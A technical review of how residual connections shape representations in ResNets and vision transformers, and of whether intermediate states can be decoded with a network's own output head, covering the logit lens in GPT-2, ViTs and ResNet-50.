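The 2016 paper also contains the best-known evidence against putting anything on the shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues trained versions of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, each with one type of shortcut in all 54 blocks, and reported the median test error of five runs per version. The error was 6.61% with identity shortcuts and 12.22% with 1×1 convolutions on the shortcuts. Multiplying both the shortcut and the branch by 0.5 gave 12.35%, and halving only the shortcut gave more than 20%, which they counted as a failure.

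The network with projections can compute everything that the network with identity shortcuts can, and more, because a 1×1 convolution can learn to copy its input. Yet its error was higher on both the training and test images. The researchers concluded that the problem lay in optimisation, the process of finding good weights, rather than in what the network could represent.

Their experiments with gates support this reading. A gate multiplies each value on the shortcut by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The error was 12.86% when training began with factors of about 0.5, and 6.91% when it began with factors very close to 1, which made the shortcut almost an identity. The two networks had the same layers and number of weights, and differed only in these starting factors.

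The proposed mechanism involves gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. Gradients travel backwards from the output. An identity shortcut passes them on unchanged, but a matrix on the shortcut transforms them, and the effects of successive matrices multiply. If every matrix shrank some component of the gradient by a tenth, about 0.3% of that component would be left after 54 blocks, but 73% after three. This explains why option C did no harm in the 34-layer network, which has only 16 blocks, and why He and colleagues did not expect a few size-changing blocks to cause serious trouble. The 12.22% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much harm ordinary stage boundaries do.

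Later measurements found less harm. Zaeemzadeh, Rahnavard and Shah (2018), in *Norm-Preservation*, compared the size of the gradient on either side of each block while networks of 83 and 164 layers trained on CIFAR-10. Only the three blocks that change the size of the state failed to preserve the size of the gradient. The researchers then moved the change of state size into a separate convolution ahead of each of these blocks, so that the block itself could have an ordinary identity shortcut. This lowered the 164-layer network's error on CIFAR-100 from 24.33% to 23.06%. Constraining the new convolution to preserve the size of the gradient lowered the error further, to 22.61%. Boundaries can therefore hamper training even when there are only three of them. The new convolution is still a learned map between two sets of channels, so the change improves training but doesn't give the network a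 shared set of coordinates.

*Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2017) gives more direct evidence that networks can train well without sharing coordinates across layers. Orhan and Pitkow replaced the identity shortcuts in fully connected networks with fixed random orthogonal matrices. Each shortcut now rotated the state into new coordinates, and the networks trained slightly better than with identity shortcuts. Less orthogonal matrices did worse. The networks were small and had no convolutions, so the result may not carry over to a ResNet on ImageNet. It still weakens any inference from the 2016 experiments to interpretability, because a shortcut can help training and still give each layer its own coordinates.

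## Evidence that residual image classifiers keep one representation per stage

Every block in a stage reads and writes the same channels, so all the blocks can work on the same features. But a block can also replace a channel's contents with something unrelated, because F(x) can include a term that cancels x. Researchers have examined trained networks to find out which happens.

### Estimates of the same features

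Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that the level of abstraction in residual networks changes from stage to stage. In their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks improve it. A new level of representation begins only where a projection changes the size of the state. This differs from a common view of deep networks, in which each layer computes a more abstract representation than the one before it, such as edges, then shapes, then objects.

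They say that such blocks preserve feature identity, and they define this statistically. Let a_i^k be the value of channel i after block k of a stage, and let A_i be the value towards which that channel is converging. Both depend on the image. The blocks preserve feature identity if

E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0

for every block k, where E is the average over images. A single estimate may be too high or too low, but the errors have to cancel out. Each block adds F_i to the channel, so a_i^k = a_i^{k−1} + F_i. Subtracting the condition for block k − 1 from the condition for block k leaves E[F_i] = 0, which means that a block's average contribution to each channel is zero. Greff and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption, especially with batch normalisation, which centres each channel (although it then adds a learned shift).

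To test the condition, the researchers ran 5,000 validation images through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and computed the mean and standard deviation of the estimation error for every block. The mean error was close to zero in the first three stages. In the fourth, the earlier blocks seemed to underestimate the final values, which the researchers took as a sign of a weakness in the architecture. The standard deviation fell from block to block in every stage, as expected if the estimates are improving.

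Neither result is strong evidence. Suppose a channel responds to edges and has an average value of 2. If a block erases the edge detector and writes a corner detector that also averages 2, the mean error is zero even though the channel now represents a different feature. The falling standard deviation is also hard to interpret. A_i cannot be observed, so a measured value has to replace it. If that value was the output of the stage's last block, which is the natural choice, the error after block k is the sum of the later blocks' contributions. That sum usually shrinks as fewer blocks remain, whatever the blocks are doing.

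Looking at what individual filters respond to gives more direct evidence. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, concluded from such visualisations that shortcuts make layers refine features. Greff and colleagues reproduce one of their examples, a filter followed through the three blocks of ResNet-50's first stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated it most were three light sources and six specular highlights, the bright spots on shiny surfaces. In later blocks, eight of the nine were specular highlights. The filter had become more selective for the highlights it already responded to, but it is only one of 256 filters.

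### Deleting and reordering blocks

If a block only improves an estimate, the network should still work without it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this by deleting parts of two trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without retraining them. The first was a 15-layer VGG, a convolutional network without shortcuts. They gave all its layers 128 channels so that they could remove any layer without causing a size mismatch. The second was a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with 54 blocks, from which they deleted one branch at a time, leaving the shortcut in place.

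Deleting any layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the ResNet made no noticeable difference, unless the block reduced the resolution, in which case the error rose modestly. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave similar results, though deleting the resolution-reducing blocks had a larger effect.

Removing a block is a fairly direct test of shared coordinates, because the next block can use the earlier state only if the channels still represent much the same things. The VGG failed every time despite its constant width, as expected for a network whose layers need not share coordinates.

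Deleting ten of the 54 blocks raised the error from 6.10% to around 20%, and deleting 20 severely reduced performance. The researchers also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, and the error rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. They could swap only blocks of matching size and left the downsampling blocks in place. Blocks therefore moved only within their own stages, so the experiment could not show what a block from one stage would do in another.

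Veit and colleagues explained these results differently, arguing that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined answer does not depend much on any single member. The shortcuts let information pass through or skip each block's branch, so n blocks create 2ⁿ paths. Removing a block from a ResNet leaves half of these paths intact, whereas removing a layer from a VGG breaks its only path. The ResNet's paths are not separate networks, however, because each branch is nonlinear and acts on the whole running sum.

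Counting paths also can't explain why some blocks matter more than others. Deleting any branch halves the number of paths, yet the downsampling blocks mattered more than the rest. Greff and colleagues' theory predicts this difference, because it holds that those blocks do more than refine an estimate. Greff and colleagues also ask how, on the ensemble view, a block can work at all when the blocks before it vary. If all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features, a missing block makes the next one's input less accurate but doesn't change what the input represents. The ensemble view needs this explanation and is compatible with it.

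The modest size of the peaks is hard to reconcile with the theory, though. When the branch of a boundary block is deleted, only the projection connects the two stages, and it acts on each position separately, so it can do little to turn edges into shapes. If the network still works well, either later blocks in the stage produce most of the new level of representation, or the new stage starts with features much like the old ones. The peaks also depend on training, since they were smaller in a network trained with stochastic depth, a method that skips randomly chosen blocks in each training step.

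### Individual channels in ResNet-18

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, asked the same question about single channels. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, two per stage, and the study covers all but the first. For each channel of a block, Longon used optimisation to generate one image that strongly activates the channel on the shortcut and another that strongly activates it at the end of the branch. The mix ratio is the channel's activation for the shortcut image divided by its activation for the branch image, both measured after the shortcut and branch are added. A high ratio means the shortcut's feature passes through, a ratio near 1 means the channel now responds to both features, and a low ratio means the branch has overwritten the shortcut's feature.

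Overwriting dominated in all three blocks at stage boundaries. The second blocks of the first three stages had a more even spread of ratios, with some channels skipping, some mixing and some overwriting. In these blocks, the channels that passed their input through had smaller branch weights. This is consistent with the network forming a new representation at each stage boundary and partly preserving it afterwards.

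The last block of the network is an exception. It has an identity shortcut, but all its channels fell into the lowest group, with a mix ratio below 0.25. Greff and colleagues' condition also fitted worst in the last stage of ResNet-50. Both networks have few blocks at that point and must produce features that the output head can use, which may leave little room for gradual refinement. An identity shortcut allows a block to keep its input features but doesn't guarantee that it will.

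Some channels add to a feature instead of just keeping or replacing it. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for channels in which the shortcut carries a small version of a pattern and the branch adds a larger one. A channel counted if its branch responded more strongly when the shortcut's preferred image was enlarged, and if the sum responded about equally to the preferred images of the shortcut and the branch. In the second block of the second stage, 23 of 128 channels met these criteria, as did 46 of 256 in the second block of the third stage (about 18% each). Such a channel might respond to a spotted texture at one scale before the block and at two scales after it.

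Replacing these channels with their average values reduced accuracy on enlarged images slightly more than replacing other channels did. The criteria rely on generated images, so some of the matches may be false. Where the matches are real, the channel still represents the same thing, but the block has extended the feature instead of correcting an estimate of it. "Refinement" therefore covers at least these two kinds of change.

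### Four networks, two with constant width

The ResNets discussed so far all change width and resolution together. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) compared four pre-activation networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two of the networks keep the same number of channels throughout.

| Network | Residual blocks | Channels | What changes between stages | Projections |
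|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 54, in three stages of 18 | 16, 32, 64 | Width and resolution | Two |
| Single-representation ResNet | 10 | 100 | Nothing: the grid stays at 32×32 | None |
| Average-pooling ResNet | 30, in three groups of 10 | 150 | Resolution only | None |
| Wide ResNet | 12, in three stages of 4 | 160, 320, 640 | Width and resolution | Two |

The researchers began with a mathematical account of refinement. The loss, written L, is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. If a block adds a small vector F(h) to the state h, then

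L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

where ∂L/∂h is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The block lowers the loss if the last term is negative, so training should favour contributions that point away from the gradient. On this account, refinement means moving the state a little way downhill at each block. L(h) is the loss that the network would have if the classifier read the state before the block, so the same classifier has to accept both states. The argument can be repeated from the last block back to the start of its stage. To go further, it would have to take the projection into account.

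In all four networks, the cosine between a block's contribution and the gradient was negative on average, and more negative in later blocks. For the last block of ResNet-110 it was about −0.1, which is much further from zero than chance would typically produce. The state there has 8×8×64 = 4,096 components, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

The next measurement was the length of each block's contribution divided by the length of the state it joins. In the single-representation and average-pooling networks, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, with contributions up to twice as long as the state. The ratio then fell steadily with depth. The early blocks of ResNet-110 and the wide ResNet changed the state much less.

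Deleting single blocks divided the networks into the same two groups. The single-representation and average-pooling networks lost most of their accuracy without one of their first blocks, especially the very first, but most of their later blocks were dispensable. No single deletion did as much damage to ResNet-110 or the wide ResNet.

Constant width therefore doesn't guarantee gradual refinement. The two networks that kept their width had the most abrupt early blocks, even though every block had an identity shortcut. The average-pooling network also shows that lowering the resolution doesn't by itself make the early blocks less abrupt.

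Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of convolutions on the main path, outside the branches. ResNet-110 and the wide ResNet have an opening convolution and two projections there, while the other networks have only the opening convolution, so their first blocks have to convert pixels into useful features. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in depth and width. ResNet-110 has 18 blocks in its first stage, so it can spread out changes that the single-representation network has to fit into ten. A fairer test would add or remove projections and keep everything else the same.

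### Accuracy after each block

The same study contains an early version of the logit lens. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the network's own classifier directly after each block of the last stage and measured validation accuracy at various points during training. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block in all four networks. The last stage includes all ten blocks of the single-representation ResNet, which has only one stage, and the last 18 of the 54 blocks in ResNet-110.

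The researchers explain in an appendix that they left out the earlier stages because the state and the classifier have different dimensions there. In ResNet-110, the channels don't match because the classifier takes 64 and the earlier stages have 16 and 32. The average-pooling network has 150 channels in every stage, so only the resolution differs. Its classifier averages over windows of 8×8 positions, so a larger grid produces more values than the classifier can take. If it averaged over the whole map instead, it could be applied to states from every stage. The study doesn't include this test, which could have separated the effect of width from that of resolution.

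To find out which images benefit from the last few blocks, the researchers looked at borderline cases, in which changing the predicted probability by less than 10 percentage points would switch the answer between right and wrong. Over the last five blocks of ResNet-110, overall accuracy hardly changed, but a considerable share of the borderline images came to be classified correctly. The researchers then applied the last block up to 20 additional times, scaling down its output to keep the state from growing too large. Accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. There were only 51 such images on average, so the gain is about five images.

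If the later blocks of a stage did the same job, they could share one set of weights. The researchers trained a ResNet-110 in which the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared weights. It performed badly at first because repeating the same operation made the activations explode. Giving each repetition its own batch normalisation solved the problem. The table gives average test errors over four runs.

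| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | About 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |
| ResNet-110 with shared blocks | About 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-38 | About 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared network did better than a shallower one with about the same number of weights, so the repeated blocks were useful. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse. The later blocks of a stage seem to do similar work, but they aren't interchangeable.

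### Vision transformers and ResNets compared

A vision transformer has no stage boundaries, so if boundaries are what separates one representation from the next, its layers should resemble one another more than a ResNet's do. Raghu and colleagues tested this in 2021 with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between layers that may have different widths. For a set of m images, it takes the dot product between the states of every pair of images at one layer, which gives an m×m matrix K. A second layer gives another such matrix, L. Then

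CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC centres both matrices, multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the products (apart from a constant factor). The result is high when the two layers agree on which images are alike.

"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" compared every pair of layers in several ViTs and in ResNets with 50 and 152 layers, mostly trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Similarity was high throughout the ViTs, even between early and late layers. The ResNets' layers fell into clear groups, with much less similarity between the lower and higher ones. The lower half of ResNet-50's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of a ViT's.

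The shortcut also carried a larger share of the state in the ViT. The ratio of the shortcut vector's length to the length of the branch's contribution, measured at each block, was much higher in ViT-B/16 than in ResNet-50. In the first half of the ViT, the class token stayed mostly unchanged while the patch vectors received large contributions. In the second half, this pattern reversed. A ViT's layers can therefore look similar overall even when parts of its state change considerably.

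ViTs and ResNets differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the stage boundaries. Raghu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on ViTs alone, training models with no shortcuts in one block. The layers before that block still resembled one another, as did the layers after it, but the two groups resembled each other very little. Removing a block's shortcuts is therefore enough to divide a network into two representations, even when the width stays the same. Accuracy fell by only 4% when the block was in the middle, so a network can work well without a continuous representation.

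CKA cannot show whether two layers use the same coordinates. Rotating a layer's states leaves their dot products unchanged, so the original and rotated states have a CKA of 1, even though an output head trained on one would not work on the other. The uniform CKA maps of ViTs are therefore consistent with a single shared space but do not prove it.

Linear probes have a similar limitation, because each probe is a separate classifier trained on one layer's states and can adapt to whatever coordinates that layer uses. With ten labelled images per ImageNet class, probes on the middle layers of the larger ViTs were more accurate than probes on ResNets. Compensating for the smaller number of channels in the early ResNet stages hardly changed the results. Probes on large ViTs trained on JFT-300M were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than probes on ViTs trained only on ImageNet, so the quality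 of intermediate states depends on training data as well as architecture.

The comparison looks less tidy in newer networks. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, studied three transformers and a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with stages. The transformers were a ViT trained to classify images, DINOv2, which learns mainly without labels, and iGPT, which predicts the next pixel. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour at layer A and finds its rank among the image's neighbours at layer B:

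Δ(A → B) ≈ (2 / N) × the average rank at B

where N is the number of images, here 10,000. The value is near 0 if the nearest neighbours stay the same and near 1 if they are shuffled at random. Like CKA, it is blind to rotations.

The imbalance mostly grew smoothly with the distance between layers in the transformers, but it varied erratically in ConvNeXt. Measured against a middle layer, ConvNeXt's imbalance was around 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of the change from one layer to the next was at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt, compared with less than 0.05 in the other models, and using more images did not smooth it out.

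If each stage kept one representation, the neighbours should change at a stage boundary and stay changed. Instead, they changed at one layer and largely returned at the next. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution is responsible, because it can combine only nearby positions, but they did not test this separately from the changes in width and resolution.

They also trained a probe for each ImageNet class at every layer, and accuracy varied more erratically across layers in ConvNeXt than in ViT or iGPT. For one class, it reached 100% early on, fell to 50% and later spiked again. These figures deserve caution because the probes were tested on only about five images of each class. The researchers trained them on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, and kept a tenth of it for testing. When they trained probes to distinguish all the classes of three other datasets, ConvNeXt's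 accuracy rose much more smoothly.

How a network is trained may matter as much as its stages. Three smaller ConvNeXts trained as classifiers had even sharper breaks between layers than the large one. The representations in a ConvNeXt trained with the method of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, changed much more smoothly from layer to layer, though still less smoothly than those in the transformers. So did those in ConvNeXt V2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images and also has an extra normalisation step. All these networks have stages, so stage boundaries alone cannot explain the irregular changes in the classifiers.

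## Decoding intermediate states with the network's own output layer

GPT-2's output head normally runs on the state after the last layer. The logit lens is the practice of running it on earlier states as well. If h_l is the state at one position after layer l, the lens computes

logits_l = W_U · LN(h_l)

where LN is the network's final layer normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix. The method needs no training, because LN and W_U come from the finished network.

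The formula follows from the running sum. The network's real output is

logits = W_U · LN(h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_{l+1}) + … + F_{L−1}(h_{L−1}))

where each F is the contribution of one later layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, note that setting all these contributions to zero leaves the formula for the lens. The result is the prediction the network would make if its remaining layers added nothing, which is also how *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it.

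The lens's prediction from h_l can differ greatly from what h_l contributes to the final answer. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its components, so the lens scales a small early state up to the size of a large late one. Suppose h_l points towards the token "cat" and the later layers add a vector twenty times as long that points towards "dog". The lens may assign "cat" a high probability even though h_l hardly affects the final logits.

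### GPT-2 layer by layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applying it to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The input was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Readouts from the first few layers sometimes made no sense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma, though the correct word was "billion".

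The middle layers had usually narrowed the candidates a great deal, although the order of the leading ones could still change. This fits the view that the network forms a rough prediction about halfway through and then refines it.

What happened to the input was more surprising. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to unembed them, so decoding the initial embedding returns roughly the input token. nostalgebraist expected the early readouts to resemble the input and the late ones the output, with a gradual change in between. The post compares readouts by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

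D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

which sums over all tokens v and is zero only if the distributions p and q are the same. By this measure, the readout after the very first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input.

KL divergence is not symmetric, however. The jump after the first layer was far smaller when measured from the input instead, as readers had suggested. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among about 50,000 tokens, so the layers had not discarded it completely.

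Another example shows how much the lens can miss. A text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at that position the word ranked low until the last layers. The network must have stored the word somewhere to copy it. The word ranked strikingly high in the readouts at the first "plasma", so late layers may have fetched it from there by attention. *PatchLens* (2026) warns more generally that information the network relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10.

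### The argument for the lens

Treating these readouts as provisional predictions assumes that the output head can take the intermediate state as input, that addition carries that state to the end of the network, and that its coordinates keep the same meaning in later layers.

A thought experiment in *interpreting GPT* shows why the last premise matters. If each layer rotated the state before using it, the network could still compute the same outputs as GPT-2, but the unembedding would turn the earlier states into nonsense. Ashkboos and colleagues modified transformers in nearly this way, giving each block a separate rotation.

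nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 is not like this. Identity shortcuts tend to keep the state in one set of coordinates unless the network gains something by switching. Training also usually includes weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours many small changes over one large one. If a change of size 1 costs 1² = 1 when a single layer makes it, ten layers that each make a tenth of it pay only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. As the post admits, this account leaves the abrupt change after the first layer unexplained.

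GPT-2 satisfies the first two premises by design. Transformers that normalise the state itself after each addition are a worse fit. Belrose and colleagues say the lens is primarily for networks that normalise only the copy each layer reads, so they leave one OPT model out of their comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that transformer layers also keep the meaning of the coordinates. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jastrzębski and of Veit on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine between the layer's contribution and the gradient of the loss was negative at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but random vectors with as many components (more than 8 million) rarely reached even 0.0006. They also removed one layer at a time. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other made the predictions almost imperceptibly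 worse. A layer can therefore usually work with the state that the layer before it would have received. The logit lens requires more than this, because it removes all the remaining layers at once.

### Failures in other language models

The lens works much less well on several of the GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT language models, which also keep one width throughout. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, and that passing each state through the network's last layer before the head helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the readouts were uninterpretable before layer 21.

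In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the current input token rather than a guess about the next one. This readout may still be accurate, since Jurafsky and Martin say that the early residual stream mostly represents the current token. But then a high logit for "dog" means that the current word is "dog" in one layer and that the next word is "dog" in another. The sizes of the states match across layers and addition carries the state forward, so these failures count against the premise that coordinates keep their meaning.

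The lens can also be biased in the same direction on every text. Suppose the later layers always add a fixed vector that raises the logit of "the" by 3. The head was trained with that vector present, so a readout without it will always give "the" too low a probability. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, both for the lens and for the network's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. This means that tokens drawn from the network's average output are 16 to 32 times less likely under the lens, by geometric mean. By comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, is only 0.0068 bits.

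This weakens the analogy between a series of readouts and a mind that revises its beliefs. As Belrose and colleagues point out, a rational observer's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction. If the lens always assigns too little probability to "the", later readouts will predictably raise it.

Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of the states at different layers of Pythia 12B, which record how strongly each pair of components varies together. After removing two outlier dimensions that first appear at layer 4 and dominated the comparison, they found that the matrices grew steadily less alike with distance between layers. The last layer often differed sharply from those before it, which is especially bad for the lens because the head was trained on the last layer's states. These differences show that the lens gives the head inputs unlike those it had in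 training. They do not prove that a direction has changed its meaning, since a layer may write to directions that earlier layers hardly used. According to *MicroLens* (2026), some methods apply a corrective matrix before the head; the tuned lens learns this matrix for each layer, while the J-lens estimates it from average derivatives.

Even a sensible readout shows only that the state aligns with a token under the network's own output head. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes this point about looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. The lens has an advantage there because every state it decodes comes from the layer that normally feeds the head, but the network still may not use the decoded value in its later computation.

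### Class labels for image patches

In a vision transformer, the classification head, a matrix that maps 768 components to class scores, takes the place of the unembedding. The head uses only the class token, so the closest equivalent of the language-model lens is to apply the head to that token after every layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this method to find the first layer at which the correct class has the highest score.

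The head can also take the vector of any single patch, although it never sees one in training. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tried this on seven ViTs, with five images from each class of a part of ImageNet that has outlines of the objects. They scored each patch as

1 − r / C

where r is the number of classes with a higher logit than the correct one and C is the number of classes. A patch scores 1 if the correct class comes first. The table gives the share of patches that did so after the last block.

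| Vision transformer | Distinguishing feature | Patches with the correct class first |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 layers, 16-pixel patches | 72.58% |
| MIIL | Better labels in pre-training | 78.52% |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% |
| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 90.35% |
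| GAP | Head averages the patches instead of reading a class token | 52.09% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% with 1,000 classes and 1% with CIFAR-100's 100 classes. The average score rose over the blocks in all seven networks, for both the class token and the patches.

In a ViT with a class token, the patch vectors that leave the last block do not affect the output, so training does not directly push them towards the right class. The most likely reason they still point to it is that the same weights process every position, so whatever moves the class token towards a class also moves the patches. The GAP network has the lowest rate even though its patches do determine the output. Only the average of its patches has to favour the correct class, so individual patches can differ.

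A patch's readout can reflect more than what the patch shows. When Vilas and colleagues stopped the patches of ViT-B/32 from attending to one another, the share of patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking their attention to the class token made no difference. In the intact network, the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of patches that showed the object and 56.24% of those that showed only its surroundings. With the object's patches removed from the input, the surroundings still gave the correct class in 38.68% of cases. A patch of grass may therefore read out as "zebra" because there are zebras elsewhere in the image, or because zebras usually appear with grass.

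They also compared their method with linear probes trained on ten images per class. Some probes recovered the class more accurately in the inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the network needed for its decision. The comparison was uneven because the researchers ranked patches for the probes by how well each one revealed the class, but ranked them for their own method with a gradient that estimates how much the class token would gain by attending more to each patch. The result therefore supports the gradient more than it supports reading the head's scores directly.

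Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, decoded every patch at every layer and showed each one's top class as an emoji. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches decoded as a cat and the toilet's as a toilet, so the readouts roughly mapped the objects. The cat's patches still decoded as a dog just before block 9, and didn't decode as a cat until just before block 10. These results come from a few chosen pictures, some of which contain several objects that have ImageNet classes. The larger study suggests that when a picture has a single object, the patches around it would often take on its label.

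Class labels also describe images poorly. Joseph notes that a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for yellow, a wing, a goldfinch or an animal, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover only some of these. In one picture, the lens labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) object to the lens for this reason in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, arguing that visual representations are far more complex than classification labels. The output matrix need not lose much information, since 1,000 scores are enough to preserve 768 components, but a list of likely classes has no entry for a cat's colour or its position in the picture.

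Takatsuki and colleagues decoded intermediate states into pictures rather than class labels. They used Kandinsky 2.2, which can generate an image from the final output of its image encoder, and gave the generator states from earlier layers. In an example with a cup, the picture began to resemble the original only around layer 30 of 48. The method did not work well for single attention heads, so the researchers developed the Diffusion Steering Lens, which amplifies one head's contribution and replaces later layers' contributions with values from a noise image. In both methods, the generator, like a classifier, is designed for states from the end of the encoder, so an unrecognisable picture from layer 10 may mean that the generator cannot decode the state, even if the state contains visual information.

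LLaVA passes image patches to a language model. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) decodes the patches' vectors with that model's output head, whose vocabulary includes words for attributes as well as objects. The depth at which the right words appeared varied between objects.

### The same premises in ResNet-50

ResNet-50's head can average over a grid of any size, but its classifier works only with 2,048 channels.

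| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Classifier accepts the state | Projections between the stage and the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 256 | No | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 512 | No | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 1,024 | No | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2,048 | Yes | 0 |

The classifier accepts the outputs of three of the 16 blocks. One of these is the final state, its usual input, which leaves two intermediate states to decode, compared with eleven in GPT-2 small.

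For those two states, the other premises are only partly supported. The network applies a ReLU to the sum after every addition. The evidence on whether the channels keep their meaning is mixed. The readouts of Jastrzębski and colleagues improved gradually through the last stage, but that stage had at least four blocks in each of their networks. In ResNet-18, whose last stage has two blocks, Longon found that the second block overwrote most of what its shortcut carried. ResNet-50's last stage has three blocks and could behave either way.

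An earlier state is easy to fit to the classifier's input size. The average of a first-stage map has 256 components, and adding 1,792 zeros gives the classifier the 2,048 it needs. Keeping only the first 256 columns of the classifier's matrix produces the same logits, because the other columns would only multiply zeros. Both methods pair, for example, channel 40 of the first stage with the weights for channel 40 of the fourth, although nothing in the network connects the two channels.

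The order of the first-stage channels is arbitrary. Suppose the first two channels average 5 and 1, and the first two classifier weights for "cat" are 2 and −1. These channels contribute 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 9 to the padded readout. Swapping them throughout the first stage, along with the matching weights in the block that leads to the second, does not change how the network classifies any image, but their contribution becomes 2 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −3. The padded readout cannot be a provisional prediction, because it depends on a channel order that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

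Padding is more defensible in a ResNet whose shortcuts also pad with zeros, such as the 34-layer network with option A shortcuts tested by He and colleagues. If the later branches added nothing, the shortcuts would carry a first-stage state to the head with zeros in the new channels. The ReLUs would not change the state, because its values are already nonnegative. The padded readout is then a true logit lens, as long as it uses only the positions that the strided shortcuts keep. It is still an open question whether the later stages preserve the meaning of the old channels.

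The corresponding method for ResNet-50 would send an early state through the remaining projections, with their normalisations and ReLUs, and then to the head. This fits the definition of the lens because it sets only the branches' contributions to zero. But each projection was trained together with a branch, so its output may mean little without that branch.

Constant width alone would not make a convolutional network's intermediate states decodable by its output layer. When Veit and colleagues deleted the last convolutional layer of their constant-width VGG, the classifier could still take the earlier state as input, but accuracy fell to chance. This deletion is effectively a logit lens, because it applies the rest of the head to the state before the deleted layer.

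No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply the logit lens to an ordinary convolutional classifier. The closest work is *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026), which describes a convolutional network designed to keep its channels aligned with the classes from pixels to labels. Its head averages the first R feature maps to score the first class, the next R to score the second, and so on. The head has no linear layer because one would mix the channels. The network's channels keep a fixed meaning across stages by design, unlike those of ResNet-50.

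### Scores at every position of the last map

ResNet-50's classifier can, however, read the last feature map one position at a time. Let f_k(p) be the value of channel k at position p, let w_ck be the classifier's weight from channel k to class c, and let N be the number of positions. Leaving out the constant bias, the logit for class c is

Σ_k w_ck × (1/N) Σ_p f_k(p) = (1/N) Σ_p M_c(p), where M_c(p) = Σ_k w_ck f_k(p)

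The head averages over positions and then applies the classifier, but both steps are linear, so they give the same result in either order. If two positions hold (4, 0) and (0, 2) and the weights are 1 and 3, averaging first gives (2, 1) and a logit of 2 + 3 = 5. Classifying first gives logits of 4 and 6, which also average to 5.

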